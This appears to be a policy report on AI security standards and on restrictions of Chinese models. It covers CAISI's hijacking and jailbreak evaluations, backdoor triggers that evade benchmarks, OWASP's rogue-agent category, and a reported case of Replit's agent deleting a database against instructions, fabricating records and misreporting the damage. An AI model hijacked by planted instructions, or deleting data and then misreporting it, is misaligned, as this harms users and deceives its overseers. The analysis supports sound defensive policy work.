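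Private companies in the US can mostly use Chinese models freely. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes the American approach in October 2026 as procurement bans, technical countermeasures and support for domestic competitors. One bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

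### High-risk suppliers in the EU

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act, the law that governs the EU's cybersecurity certificates. The revision would let the EU designate countries that raise cybersecurity concerns and restrict high-risk suppliers from those countries in sensitive parts of critical sectors, such as energy and telecoms. The proposal grew out of the dispute over Huawei and ZTE in 5G networks, where the EU's voluntary advice of 2020 had produced uneven results.

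The proposal combines certification, which depends on what a product does, with restrictions that depend largely on who controls its supplier. Chinese AI models aren't the main target, but a model built into a restricted system could be affected. The European Parliament and the member states must both approve the text, which usually takes more than a year, and it seems not to have become law by late 2026.

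### China's registration system

China's rules for public chatbots do better on the first two questions because they include numerical pass rates and apply to both foreign and domestic developers. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* cites this to defend similar American screening.

Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* reports that China has not approved any American models. But American companies officially don't allow access from China, so the lack of approvals doesn't show that any of their models failed China's test. An American company that did apply would have to make its chatbot respect "core socialist values", which would be commercially and politically awkward at home.

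Chinese authorities have also told users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that they said allowed American surveillance of users. This looks much more like the American treatment of DeepSeek, because it names one foreign company and gives it no obvious way to return to the market.

| Measure | Measurable property? | Applies to domestic models? | Can a foreign supplier pass? | Position in late 2026 |
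|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek's app | Yes, handling of personal data | Yes | Yes, DeepSeek did | Ended in April 2025 |
| DeepSeek provisions of the US defence act | No | No | DeepSeek can't | Law since December 2025 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | No | No | Not if associated with the four countries | Bill |
| High-risk supplier rules in the revised EU Cybersecurity Act | Mostly no | Mostly no | Difficult for suppliers from designated countries | Proposal |
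| China's registration of chatbots | Yes, including political content | Yes | Possible on paper, but no American model has approval | In force |
| China's instruction to avoid Anthropic's models | Security flaws alleged, but no test set | No | No clear route | In effect |

### What did the American tests find?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests advanced models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. On 30 September 2025, it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) alongside OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

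| What CAISI measured | Result | Security or safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as frontier American ones to follow malicious instructions | Security |
| Jailbreaking | With a common technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American models | Depends on the definition |
| Political content | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives | Neither, though it could become a societal-scale harm |
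| Performance | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model | Neither |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance | Neither |

The hijacking test is the only one that clearly measures AI security. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090 address these dangers, and a buyer would have good reason to care about them whatever country the model came from.

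CAISI's political test, which counts how often chatbots repeat what the Chinese Communist Party says, has a counterpart in China, where TC260 requires chatbots to avoid answers that offend the party. A chatbot that fails the Chinese test can't register, whereas CAISI only publishes a score. Neither test has much to do with protecting a system from attack.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made the evaluation look less neutral than it was. He said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The second conclusion doesn't follow from a test of one company, because a French or Canadian model might have resisted hijacking well.

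A better objection to the method is that "twelve times as likely" doesn't tell a buyer how often an agent fails, because it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. Another is that the results depend on the choice of attacks, since a model can look secure until testers try harder to break it. CAISI itself found that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but that attacks succeeded far more often once testers designed new ones for it.

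### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's later results were more favorable to Chinese developers, which makes it hard to argue that CAISI rigs its tests. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI put the model about eight months behind the American frontier but found it cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, partly reversing the earlier finding on cost. CAISI also said it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. The published findings covered capability and cost, not hijacking or jailbreaking, so buyers couldn't tell from them whether DeepSeek had fixed its main security weakness.

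CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more informative on security. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is a Beijing company, and GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks and used the most effective one for each of four malicious tasks and each of three delivery routes (emails, calendar events and documents). None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept devising new attacks, GLM-5.2 was hijacked sooner than closed American models but later than the other open-weight models tested.

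So a Chinese model can do well on a real security property, which weakens the prediction published a month later in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) that no Chinese model would "come close" to passing a proper standard.

GLM-5.2 did worse on misuse. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building software exploits with no malicious purpose stated. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. These are safety weaknesses because neither result required an attack on the model.

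In its comparison of safeguards, CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers run around them, but ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights on CAISI's own servers. It warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results. The comparison is the right one for a company that plans to download the model and add no filters, but it is weaker evidence of how well each developer trained its model.

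Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, according to CAISI, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of doing so for a recent Zhipu model at a few thousand dollars. Because this is also true of American open-weight models, a rule requiring safeguards that users couldn't remove would exclude OpenAI's gpt-oss as well as GLM-5.2. That would conflict with the aims of officials who want more American open-weight models.

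By July 2026 CAISI was working with Britain's AI Security Institute on a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI cautioned that its estimate of the model's overall cyber capability came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. Britain's involvement may make the findings harder to dismiss as American protectionism, though China is unlikely to see Britain as neutral.

### Would trade law stop an origin ban?

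The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade sets tests similar to the three questions above. Under Article 2, a country's technical regulations must treat imports no less favourably than similar domestic products, and must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as national security. The agreement also requires countries to write their regulations in terms of performance where appropriate. A rule based on a relevant international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless someone shows otherwise.

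A government that required all models to resist hijacking, and tested them all in the same way, would therefore be in a fairly strong legal position. A ban based only on a model's country of origin might fall outside this agreement, because it doesn't specify product characteristics as a technical regulation does. In that case, the WTO's general rules against discrimination and import bans would apply.

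Those rules have large gaps. The technical barriers agreement covers goods, but a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. Weights that anyone can download for free don't fit either category well. The agreement also excludes specifications for government purchases. A separate procurement agreement binds only the countries that have joined it, and China has not. DeepSeek's exclusion from American defence contracts therefore probably falls outside both agreements.

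A government can also invoke a security exception. The one for goods lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations, and the one for services is similar. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia decided that it could review whether those circumstances existed. The United States rejects this reading. When panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has lacked the members to hear cases since 2019. A Chinese complaint about AI would probably also end in an appeal that the body cannot hear.

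### The case that the threats are real

The House committees argue mainly for early action. Congress heard warnings about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. An AI model may be harder to trace than this equipment, since a company can download, adapt and rename it, then build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

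The committees also argue that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. If that is right, it is the best reason for an origin rule, because a standard can't cover a property that nobody can measure. War on the Rocks describes hidden triggers that security teams struggle to find and that let a compromised model pass leading safety benchmarks. About 250 planted documents can be enough to create a backdoor, so a developer who controls all the training data could easily create one.

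Most of the published evidence concerns what is possible, not what Chinese developers have done. The closest thing to a suspicious case comes from the security company CrowdStrike. According to Just Security, the company found through testing that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the prompt touched on subjects that the Communist Party considers sensitive. This could be deliberate sabotage or an accidental result of training the model to avoid those subjects.

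Lohn (2026) suggests that the Chinese government has much the same fears about American models, including hidden triggers and losing access in a crisis. CNAS (2026) adds that foreign dependence on Chinese models gives Beijing leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". An origin ban addresses this dependence, but a security standard can't, because users of even a perfectly secure model still depend on whoever makes the next version.

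Some of the other threats have little to do with buying Chinese models. The House committees cite a series of breaches at South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Even if the banks had banned DeepSeek from their own systems, the attacker could still have downloaded the model.

### The case against exclusion

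Shutting out rivals' models can make a country less secure. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards blocked the request as hacking. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own computers, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The article also mentions a letter from 179 AI companies urging the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Many of those companies benefit from cheap models, so the letter is better evidence that the models are in demand than that they are safe.

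A larger worry is that other countries will stop trusting security findings if they often come with commercial complaints. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an American cybersecurity advisory issued in September, accuses six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. Moonshot denies having distilled Kimi K3 from other models. If the accusations are true, American developers have a serious grievance, but distillation doesn't in itself make a model less secure for its users.

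This could also affect standards committees. Chinese experts would have less reason to help SC 27 write a precise hijacking test if they expected the United States to use it against Chinese companies, or to ban those companies even if they passed. There is no clear sign of such damage yet. SC 27 published ISO/IEC 27090 ten months after the American defence act became law, but this is weak evidence of continued cooperation because the text was nearly finished by then and contains no requirements that a company could fail.

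The two Just Security articles propose common tests for American and foreign models, but differ on what to test. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* would have NIST write voluntary standards that buyers and then federal procurement could adopt, as happened with its rules for protecting sensitive information held by defence contractors. The tests would cover hijacking, jailbreaks and backdoors, but also "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". That last item would make it very hard to get a committee with Chinese members to accept the standard. The results would then support restrictions on particular developers or uses, which could again treat models differently by country of origin.

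*Regulate, Don't Ban* instead proposes making access to the American market depend on tests for cyber risks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Any model that passed could enter, so the answer to all three questions would be yes if the tests were fair. The rule would also bring safety work into market regulation, since a model can escape human control without an attacker. The obstacle is as much in the United States as in China. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House's August framework relies on voluntary cooperation from developers and excludes open models. If the same rule applied to both countries' models, the United States would have to make the tests compulsory for its own companies before it could turn away a Chinese model for failing them.

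## How much do industry consortia decide?

Industry groups have supplied many of the terms, examples and experts behind formal AI security standards, but few of the binding rules. The best-documented case is OWASP, a software security non-profit. ETSI's standard EN 304 223 refers readers to an OWASP guide under 10 of its 13 principles, but a company can meet the standard without consulting it. OWASP also goes further than ETSI on misbehaviour by listing misaligned agents among its top ten risks.

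### Who pays and who decides?

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives its sponsors the most formal control. OASIS Open, a body that develops software standards, launched it in July 2024. The premier sponsors were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal, and the other founders included Anthropic and OpenAI (OASIS Open, 2024). A year later CoSAI had more than 45 partner organisations, according to its *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025).

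Anyone can contribute to CoSAI's drafts, but CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* explains that a governing board approves the official documents, and that each sponsoring organisation has one vote on the board. The technical steering committee, which has some seats for academics, non-profits and governments, has one vote in total. The committee's first leaders came from IBM and Anthropic, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024).

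OWASP depends more on individual volunteers. Its GenAI Security Project began in 2023 with a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, and by September 2026 it had more than 30,000 members, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026). Volunteers draft the documents, outside experts review them, and the public can comment, but national standards bodies have no vote.

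Companies help pay for this. OWASP (2024) announced a sponsorship programme for the project in November 2024, and OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Become A Sponsor* offers to put sponsors' logos in each document the project produces. The sponsors come from both the United States and its rival China. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was one of nine that joined in April 2025, according to OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Gen AI Security Project Announces Nine New Sponsors* (2025).

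A separate OWASP project, the AI Exchange, maintains a free online guide to securing all kinds of AI. The guide has grown to 383 pages, and the project credits 83 contributors from 25 countries. Its *AI Exchange Charter* gives the project's aim as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards".

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit with corporate members, runs certification schemes. Its main AI document is the AI Controls Matrix of July 2025, which has 243 control objectives. MITRE ATLAS, launched in 2021, is a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. MITRE's staff maintain it and accept contributions from companies, but MITRE gets most of its money from the US government, so ATLAS is only partly an industry project.

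### How fast do they work?

| Date | Body | Document |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | OWASP | 2025 edition of its top ten for language model applications |
| February 2025 | OWASP | First catalogue of threats to agents |
| July 2025 | CoSAI | Principles for secure agents |
| July 2025 | CSA | AI Controls Matrix |
| 8 December 2025 | ETSI | EN 304 223 |
| 10 December 2025 | OWASP | Top 10 for Agentic Applications |
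| 3 June 2026 | OWASP | Report on agent security, with a maturity framework |
| 3 August 2026 | OWASP | 2026 edition of its top ten for language model applications |
| 1 September 2026 | OWASP | Agent Control Standard |
| 14 October 2026 | ISO and IEC | ISO/IEC 27090 |

OWASP published a top ten list about ten months after its first catalogue of threats to AI agents. EN 304 223 took 19 months from the British consultation, and ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years. The comparison slightly favours OWASP, because its lists don't require anyone to withdraw conflicting national standards.

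The bigger difference is how quickly the documents are updated. OWASP's June 2026 report covered an attack from that March, in which a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a component of many AI agents, was on a public software library for three hours and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. The AI Exchange has already added an example from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. ISO/IEC 27090 was published after both incidents, but ISO had registered its final draft in March.

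Publishing guidance quickly also has drawbacks. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, admitted in *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (Poireault, 2026) that there is "a cognitive tax" on readers who keep getting new guidance. Contracts also need a fixed text, which a guide that volunteers continually edit doesn't provide.

(The Agent Control Standard is a standard in name only for now. No recognised standards body has adopted it, and it is too new to have become a de facto standard.)

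### From OWASP to ETSI

The implementation guide that the British government commissioned from Sotiropoulos was the most direct route into a formal standards body. DSIT officials and the NCSC reviewed each version, and ETSI later published its own edition as a technical report. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides hosted by NIST, calls the guide part of the ETSI standard in its author biography. That overstates the guide's status, because it isn't binding.

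ETSI's guide includes the OWASP term "excessive agency" among its examples of threats, but the binding provisions don't contain it. The term was sixth on OWASP's 2025 list for language models.

ETSI's EN 304 223 lists relevant publications under 11 of its 13 principles. The AI Exchange appears under ten of them (principles 1 to 9 and 12).

| Publication | Principles that refer to it |
|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | 10 |
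| NCSC and partners' guidelines of 2023 | 7 |
| World Economic Forum and IBM's framework for generative AI | 7 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 5 |
| Cisco's responsible AI framework | 5 |
| NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails | 4 |
| Google's guide to its Secure AI Framework | 3 |
| Amazon's AI adoption framework | 2 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 1 |

OWASP's guide is cited more often than the government guidelines that the British code developed from. But all of these references are informative, so a company can conform without the documents.

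ETSI cites the AI Exchange without a date or version, and under ETSI's rules an undated reference means the latest version. OWASP's volunteers can therefore change what ETSI's readers find there without a vote by any national body. The reference is not binding, which keeps this from being a serious problem, and leaving it undated lets ETSI point to current advice without reopening the standard.

### How much of ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282 came from OWASP?

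OWASP is linked to both standards mainly through Rob van der Veer, who founded its AI Exchange and works for Software Improvement Group, a company that assesses software. His *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* (2024) already listed him as a member of the groups working on ISO/IEC 27090, ISO/IEC 27091 and the EU's AI cybersecurity requirements. By 2026 he was co-editor of the EU standard, according to SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026). An editor has a lot of influence over wording, but the committee and the national bodies still have to accept it.

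In February 2025, van der Veer told OWASP's board that the Exchange had succeeded in contributing its framework to both projects. The message, *OWASP's role in standardization* (van der Veer, 2025), proposed a publicity campaign presenting OWASP as the source of "pragmatic" standards at a time when people worried that AI regulation was stifling innovation. It suggested a press release the following month, when the results of a consultation on the EU draft were due. The campaign would have been premature, because CEN-CENELEC didn't submit prEN 18282 to public enquiry until 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date.

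It is uncertain how much the Exchange contributed to ISO/IEC 27090. The Exchange claims on its home page that it "shaped" the standard. Akto, a company that sells AI security products, says the Exchange contributed 70 pages to it and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27091. But the public draft of ISO/IEC 27090 that BSI issued in April 2025 had only 56 pages, so the working group must have cut or condensed much of that material if it used any of it. The Exchange has also waived its copyright, so a committee can use its text without credit, which makes borrowing hard to trace.

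The Exchange's contributor list names 17 people as reviewers of the draft AI Act security standard in summer 2026. Nine of them are in the United States and five in EU countries. One works for OpenAI, and another for Straiker, which sells security for AI agents and sponsors OWASP's work. The United States has no vote at CEN, so the Exchange gave Americans an informal way to take part. The list doesn't show how many of the reviewers' comments JTC 21 accepted.

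OWASP's work on agents has had less effect on the January 2026 working draft. According to Nannini and colleagues, OWASP's top ten for agents was part of the research that came too late for that draft. Publishing quickly gives a consortium little influence if the committee has already settled its outline.

Other groups have their own routes. MITRE's staff helped write NIST's draft cybersecurity profile for AI. OASIS can submit its standards to ISO and IEC through a shortened procedure, as it did with the OpenDocument format for office files. CoSAI doesn't seem to have used this procedure yet. OWASP has set up an *ISO Liaison Working Group* to formalise its connection to ISO. Liaison organisations can send experts and comment on drafts, but they can't vote.

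### Evidence of adoption

Most of the evidence that companies use these documents comes from the groups that publish them. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA refer to OWASP's work on agents in their own publications, and that GoDaddy has put OWASP's proposal for naming agents into production. Readers can check the Microsoft and NVIDIA references, which show that the companies' researchers took the work seriously, but not that any product follows it.

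Fujitsu, a sponsor, also says in a statement released by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) that it uses OWASP's mappings when developing tools that scan agents for vulnerabilities. However, Fujitsu makes AI security tools, so its use differs from that of a hospital or bank trying to secure its own agent.

CSA has the most promising source of independent evidence. In October 2025 it extended its public register of cloud providers' security to AI, and anyone can look up a company there. Companies can publish a self-assessment against the AI Controls Matrix, and a higher level also requires certification to ISO/IEC 42001. The lower level depends on what companies report about themselves.

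OWASP has published a mapping between its list of risks for AI agents and AIUC-1, a set of requirements from a company that certifies and insures AI agents. An auditor could use it to turn OWASP's risks into questions for a client. The mapping alone doesn't show that any auditor has done so, and no public tender seems to require suppliers to address OWASP's list.

That could change. The payment card industry's security standard, which card companies enforce through contracts, has cited OWASP's older web application guidance as an example of good secure coding practice. But a top ten list is awkward to enforce because it names problems without defining what counts as compliance.

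### What do the lists cover besides attacks?

Eight of the ten entries on OWASP's list for agents mainly describe attacks or weaknesses that attackers exploit, such as hijacked goals, stolen privileges and poisoned memory. The other two can occur without an attacker.

One is cascading failure. In an example from Sotiropoulos's slides, a security agent misclassifies ordinary network traffic as an attack, other agents accept its alert, and together they shut down systems that were working normally.

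The other is "rogue agents", the tenth entry, which the slides define as agents that become "misaligned or compromised", including through gradual drift in behaviour. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a vendor's summary, also lists agents that appear compliant while pursuing hidden objectives. OWASP's example is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database in 2025 despite instructions to change nothing. It also invented thousands of records and falsely reported that the deletion couldn't be undone.

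The wording is inconsistent, as a shorter definition in the same slides refers to "compromised or malicious agents". Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training page, uses almost the same phrase. Under the shorter definition, an agent that falsifies delivery dates to meet its manager's target might not count, because it is neither compromised nor malicious. The Replit example supports the broader reading.

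OWASP still proposes the remedies a security team would use. The slides recommend limiting the tools an agent can use, requiring approval for individual actions, watching for unusual behaviour and treating anomalies like insider threats. These measures would help contain a misaligned agent, but none of them involves training a model to make misalignment less likely.

Cisco's taxonomy, by Chang and colleagues, goes beyond attacks in a different way, by including 25 categories of harmful content that apply even if nobody attacked the model. The categories fall into five groups: safety harms and toxicity (16), failures of accuracy or professional limits (four), cyber abuse (two), intellectual property violations (two), and privacy (one). But an agent that misbehaves on its own still has no clear place in the taxonomy.

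| What happens | OWASP's lists | Cisco's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's hidden instruction makes an agent falsify records | Goal hijack | Goal hijacking |
| An agent falsifies records to reach a target | Rogue agents, on the broader reading | No clear place |
| A chatbot invents medical advice | Misinformation | Hallucinations; unauthorised medical advice |
| A chatbot answers a plain question about making a weapon | No clear place | Weapons |
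| A recruitment tool ranks women below equally qualified men | No clear place | No clear place |

OWASP therefore covers more of what agents do than Cisco does, but less of what chatbots say. Neither has a category for unfair decisions, which are a central concern of the EU's AI Act.

OWASP has been giving more weight to what agents themselves do. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third on its 2026 list of security risks for language models, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The June 2026 report argued that separate teams can no longer handle safety and security for systems that act autonomously on live data. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* explains that an attacker would exploit the same permissions that let the Replit agent delete a database.

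Companies can use the maturity framework in that report to apply the argument to their own decisions. It is a grid with six levels of adoption, from AI tools that staff use without permission (AT0) to agents a company builds itself (AT5), and four levels of governance, from no specific policy (0) to continuous monitoring with a means of pausing the agent (3). A company finds the cell where its two levels meet. If the cell is red, the company should either improve its controls or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy.

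The agent that deleted PocketOS's database would be at AT4, because it ran code with cloud privileges. A company with little logging and no policy for such an agent would probably fall in a red cell, whether or not it had considered the threat from hackers. The framework is only advisory, but it addresses the mismatch between an agent's power and the oversight it receives more directly than EN 304 223 does.

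CoSAI has made a smaller move towards safety. The proposed outputs of its work on risk governance include responsible scaling policies, which commit a developer to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable.

### When vendors define the problem

OWASP named 11 people on the expert review board for its agent list. At least six worked for companies that sell AI or security products: two for Microsoft and one each for Amazon, Cisco, Oracle and Zenity. Three more came from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) also said in its press release that the board included a representative of the European Commission, but none of the 11 was listed as working there. It may have been referring to a member whom OWASP describes as an adviser to the EU.

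These people know the subject, and a review board without them would probably have missed some of the attacks. Their employers also profit when customers take the threats seriously. In the same press release, the security company HUMAN listed goal hijacking and "rogue autonomous behaviors" among the threats it had been preparing the industry for, then recommended its own product. In March 2026 OWASP noted that larger security companies had bought five of its former sponsors, and presented this as a sign of how its frameworks had shaped the market.

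The AI Exchange has rules against promoting commercial tools, and contributors must disclose their connection to any tool or article they cite. Yet its list of sponsorship benefits includes taking part in developing "global AI security guidelines, standards, and regulations". Since anyone can contribute for free, this may be just a sales pitch, but it's an odd benefit for a standards project to advertise.

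Cisco provides a clearer example of bias. Chang and colleagues compare Cisco's taxonomy with others on seven points and give it "Yes" on all seven. MITRE ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and OWASP's lists get one "Yes" each. OWASP gets "No" for content safety, but "Partial" would have been fairer, because its 2025 list included misinformation, which is one of Cisco's own content categories.

Moving the work to a formal committee wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because companies employ many of the experts there too. But in a formal committee, national bodies can vote down a draft that favors one group of suppliers too much. The two systems work best in sequence, with a consortium quickly proposing terms and examples and a slower formal committee then deciding what becomes a requirement. This depends on the committee checking the material rather than just copying it.

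The Frontier Model Forum shows how incentives differ when an industry body has a safety remit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only companies that develop the most advanced models can join, and members fund the Forum. It publishes reports on subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities. It also helped set up a research fund of more than $10 million and arranged for members to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

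Security vendors and frontier developers both know more than outsiders do, but vendors gain from a long list of threats because they can sell a defence against each one, while developers gain from a short list of unacceptable risks because each one could delay a product. The Forum also lacks OWASP's large body of independent practitioners, since few people outside its member companies can test an unreleased frontier model. EN 304 223 doesn't cite any of the Forum's publications.

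Security organisations set up MOSAIC in April 2026 to coordinate their guidance. Its founders were CoSAI, OWASP, the SANS Institute, NIST, CSA, the Center for Internet Security and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. The Forum was not a founder of this group either. When CoSAI launched, CoSAI (2024) complained that developers faced "a patchwork of guidelines and standards". Two years later, CoSAI's own guidance was among the guidance that MOSAIC was set up to coordinate.

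One of MOSAIC's first tasks is to agree on common definitions of "safety", "security" and "risk". NIST has worked on both harm from AI and attacks on it, but the other founders are mainly security organisations. If the founders agree, their definition of safety could spread through the guides that formal committees already use.

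## Does the security framing crowd out work on safety?

Critics of the security framing fear that safety work will get less attention, money and authority when security organisations set the priorities. The best-documented test case is the British AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers removed bias from its remit, but its work on misalignment grew.

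### Securitization or ordinary risk management?

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In their theory, a speaker with authority declares that something threatens the survival of a "referent object", such as a nation. Securitization succeeds only if an audience accepts this claim, and the speaker can then take exceptional measures that people would normally reject.

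Securitisation theory studies how leaders persuade people to treat threats as emergencies, without denying that the threats are real. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of François Hollande, who declared France at war after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and ordered a state of emergency.

It can be hard to tell whether an audience has agreed. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, mentions a study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for which Tony Blair won Parliament's approval but not the public's.

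The table shows how the theory applies to EN 304 223 and to the renaming of the institute, which Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference.

| Element | EN 304 223 | Renaming of the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | DSIT, then ETSI | Peter Kyle |
| Threatened object | AI systems and the organisations that use them | "Our institutions, democratic values, and way of life" |
| Audience | Consultation respondents and national standards bodies | The public, Parliament and allied governments |
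| Measures | Voluntary requirements | A criminal misuse team and closer work with defence and security agencies |

Kyle's language fits the theory fairly well, but the measures were routine administrative ones. The standard hardly fits the theory, because it lets companies choose their own risk tolerance.

The concept of "riskification" in Corry (2012), *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, describes standard-writing better than securitization does. Securitization deals with direct causes of harm, such as a hacker planning an attack, while riskification deals with the conditions that make harm possible, such as an agent with more permissions than it needs. Riskification leads to long-term precautions. Security standards name attackers, but they mostly require precautions of this kind.

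Alarming language often leads to routine measures. *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, an article on climate politics, describes how talk of apocalypse has mostly produced piecemeal, technocratic policies. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* found a similar pattern in AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which terms appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. The term most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. In the EU texts, the terms with the most influential connections were procedural, led by "conformity assessment".

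Word patterns suggest that each government assigns AI safety to the kind of institution it already has. This could crowd out safety work even if no one declares an emergency, though word patterns can't show how officials spend their time.

### The argument for crowding out

The strongest version of the argument that security crowds out safety combines five mechanisms. Experts who spend a year on prompt injection have less time to work on discrimination. A ministry that has paid for hacking tests may feel it has paid for AI safety. Once officials define the problem as attacks, a proposal on biased decisions no longer fits the programme. Secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing the gap. Buyers who see that a product is "secure" assume it is also safe and stop asking for anything more.

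A fall in safety's share of spending does not by itself show that security has crowded it out. Suppose an institute's budget grows from £100 million to £150 million, with security spending rising from £40 million to £80 million and safety spending from £60 million to £70 million. Safety's share falls from 60% to 47% even though its budget has grown. Security has crowded it out only if safety would otherwise have received more than £70 million. Nobody can observe what safety would otherwise have received, so a test has to look for the effects each mechanism would produce.

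### What the government took out of the remit

The institute's founding plan, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), covered both safety and security. It listed four priorities for testing: AI's potential to help malicious users, its effects on society (including biased outputs and systemic discrimination), the strength of safeguards, and loss of control.

In an early experiment, the AI Safety Institute (2024) gave a language model profiles of teenagers and asked it for career advice. When a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, the figure fell to 13%, and the model usually recommended becoming a historian.

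A year later, the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear who would now deal with such harms. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

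*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, objected that all the harms the government named had a clear perpetrator, while AI systems had already deceived people and resisted shutdown without one. It compared the new focus to worrying only about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objected to the AI Security Institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Khlaaf (2025), in AI Now's statement, welcomed signs that the AI Security Institute might investigate military uses of AI but warned against using "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" to approve systems before they were ready. Khlaaf also called for evaluators independent of industry. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement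 with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the AI Security Institute tests.

The government replied ten days after the announcement. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that the department handled bias elsewhere, through its Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. Kyle (2025) also wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the change matched public expectations of such a body. In both texts, Kyle said that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

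The word "always" is wrong about bias, because the institute's founding plan listed bias and the institute had run tests for it. Kyle didn't say that the Fairness Innovation Challenge would take over those tests or receive more money. But the reply answered the Center for AI Policy, since it kept dangerous behaviour by models within the institute's remit.

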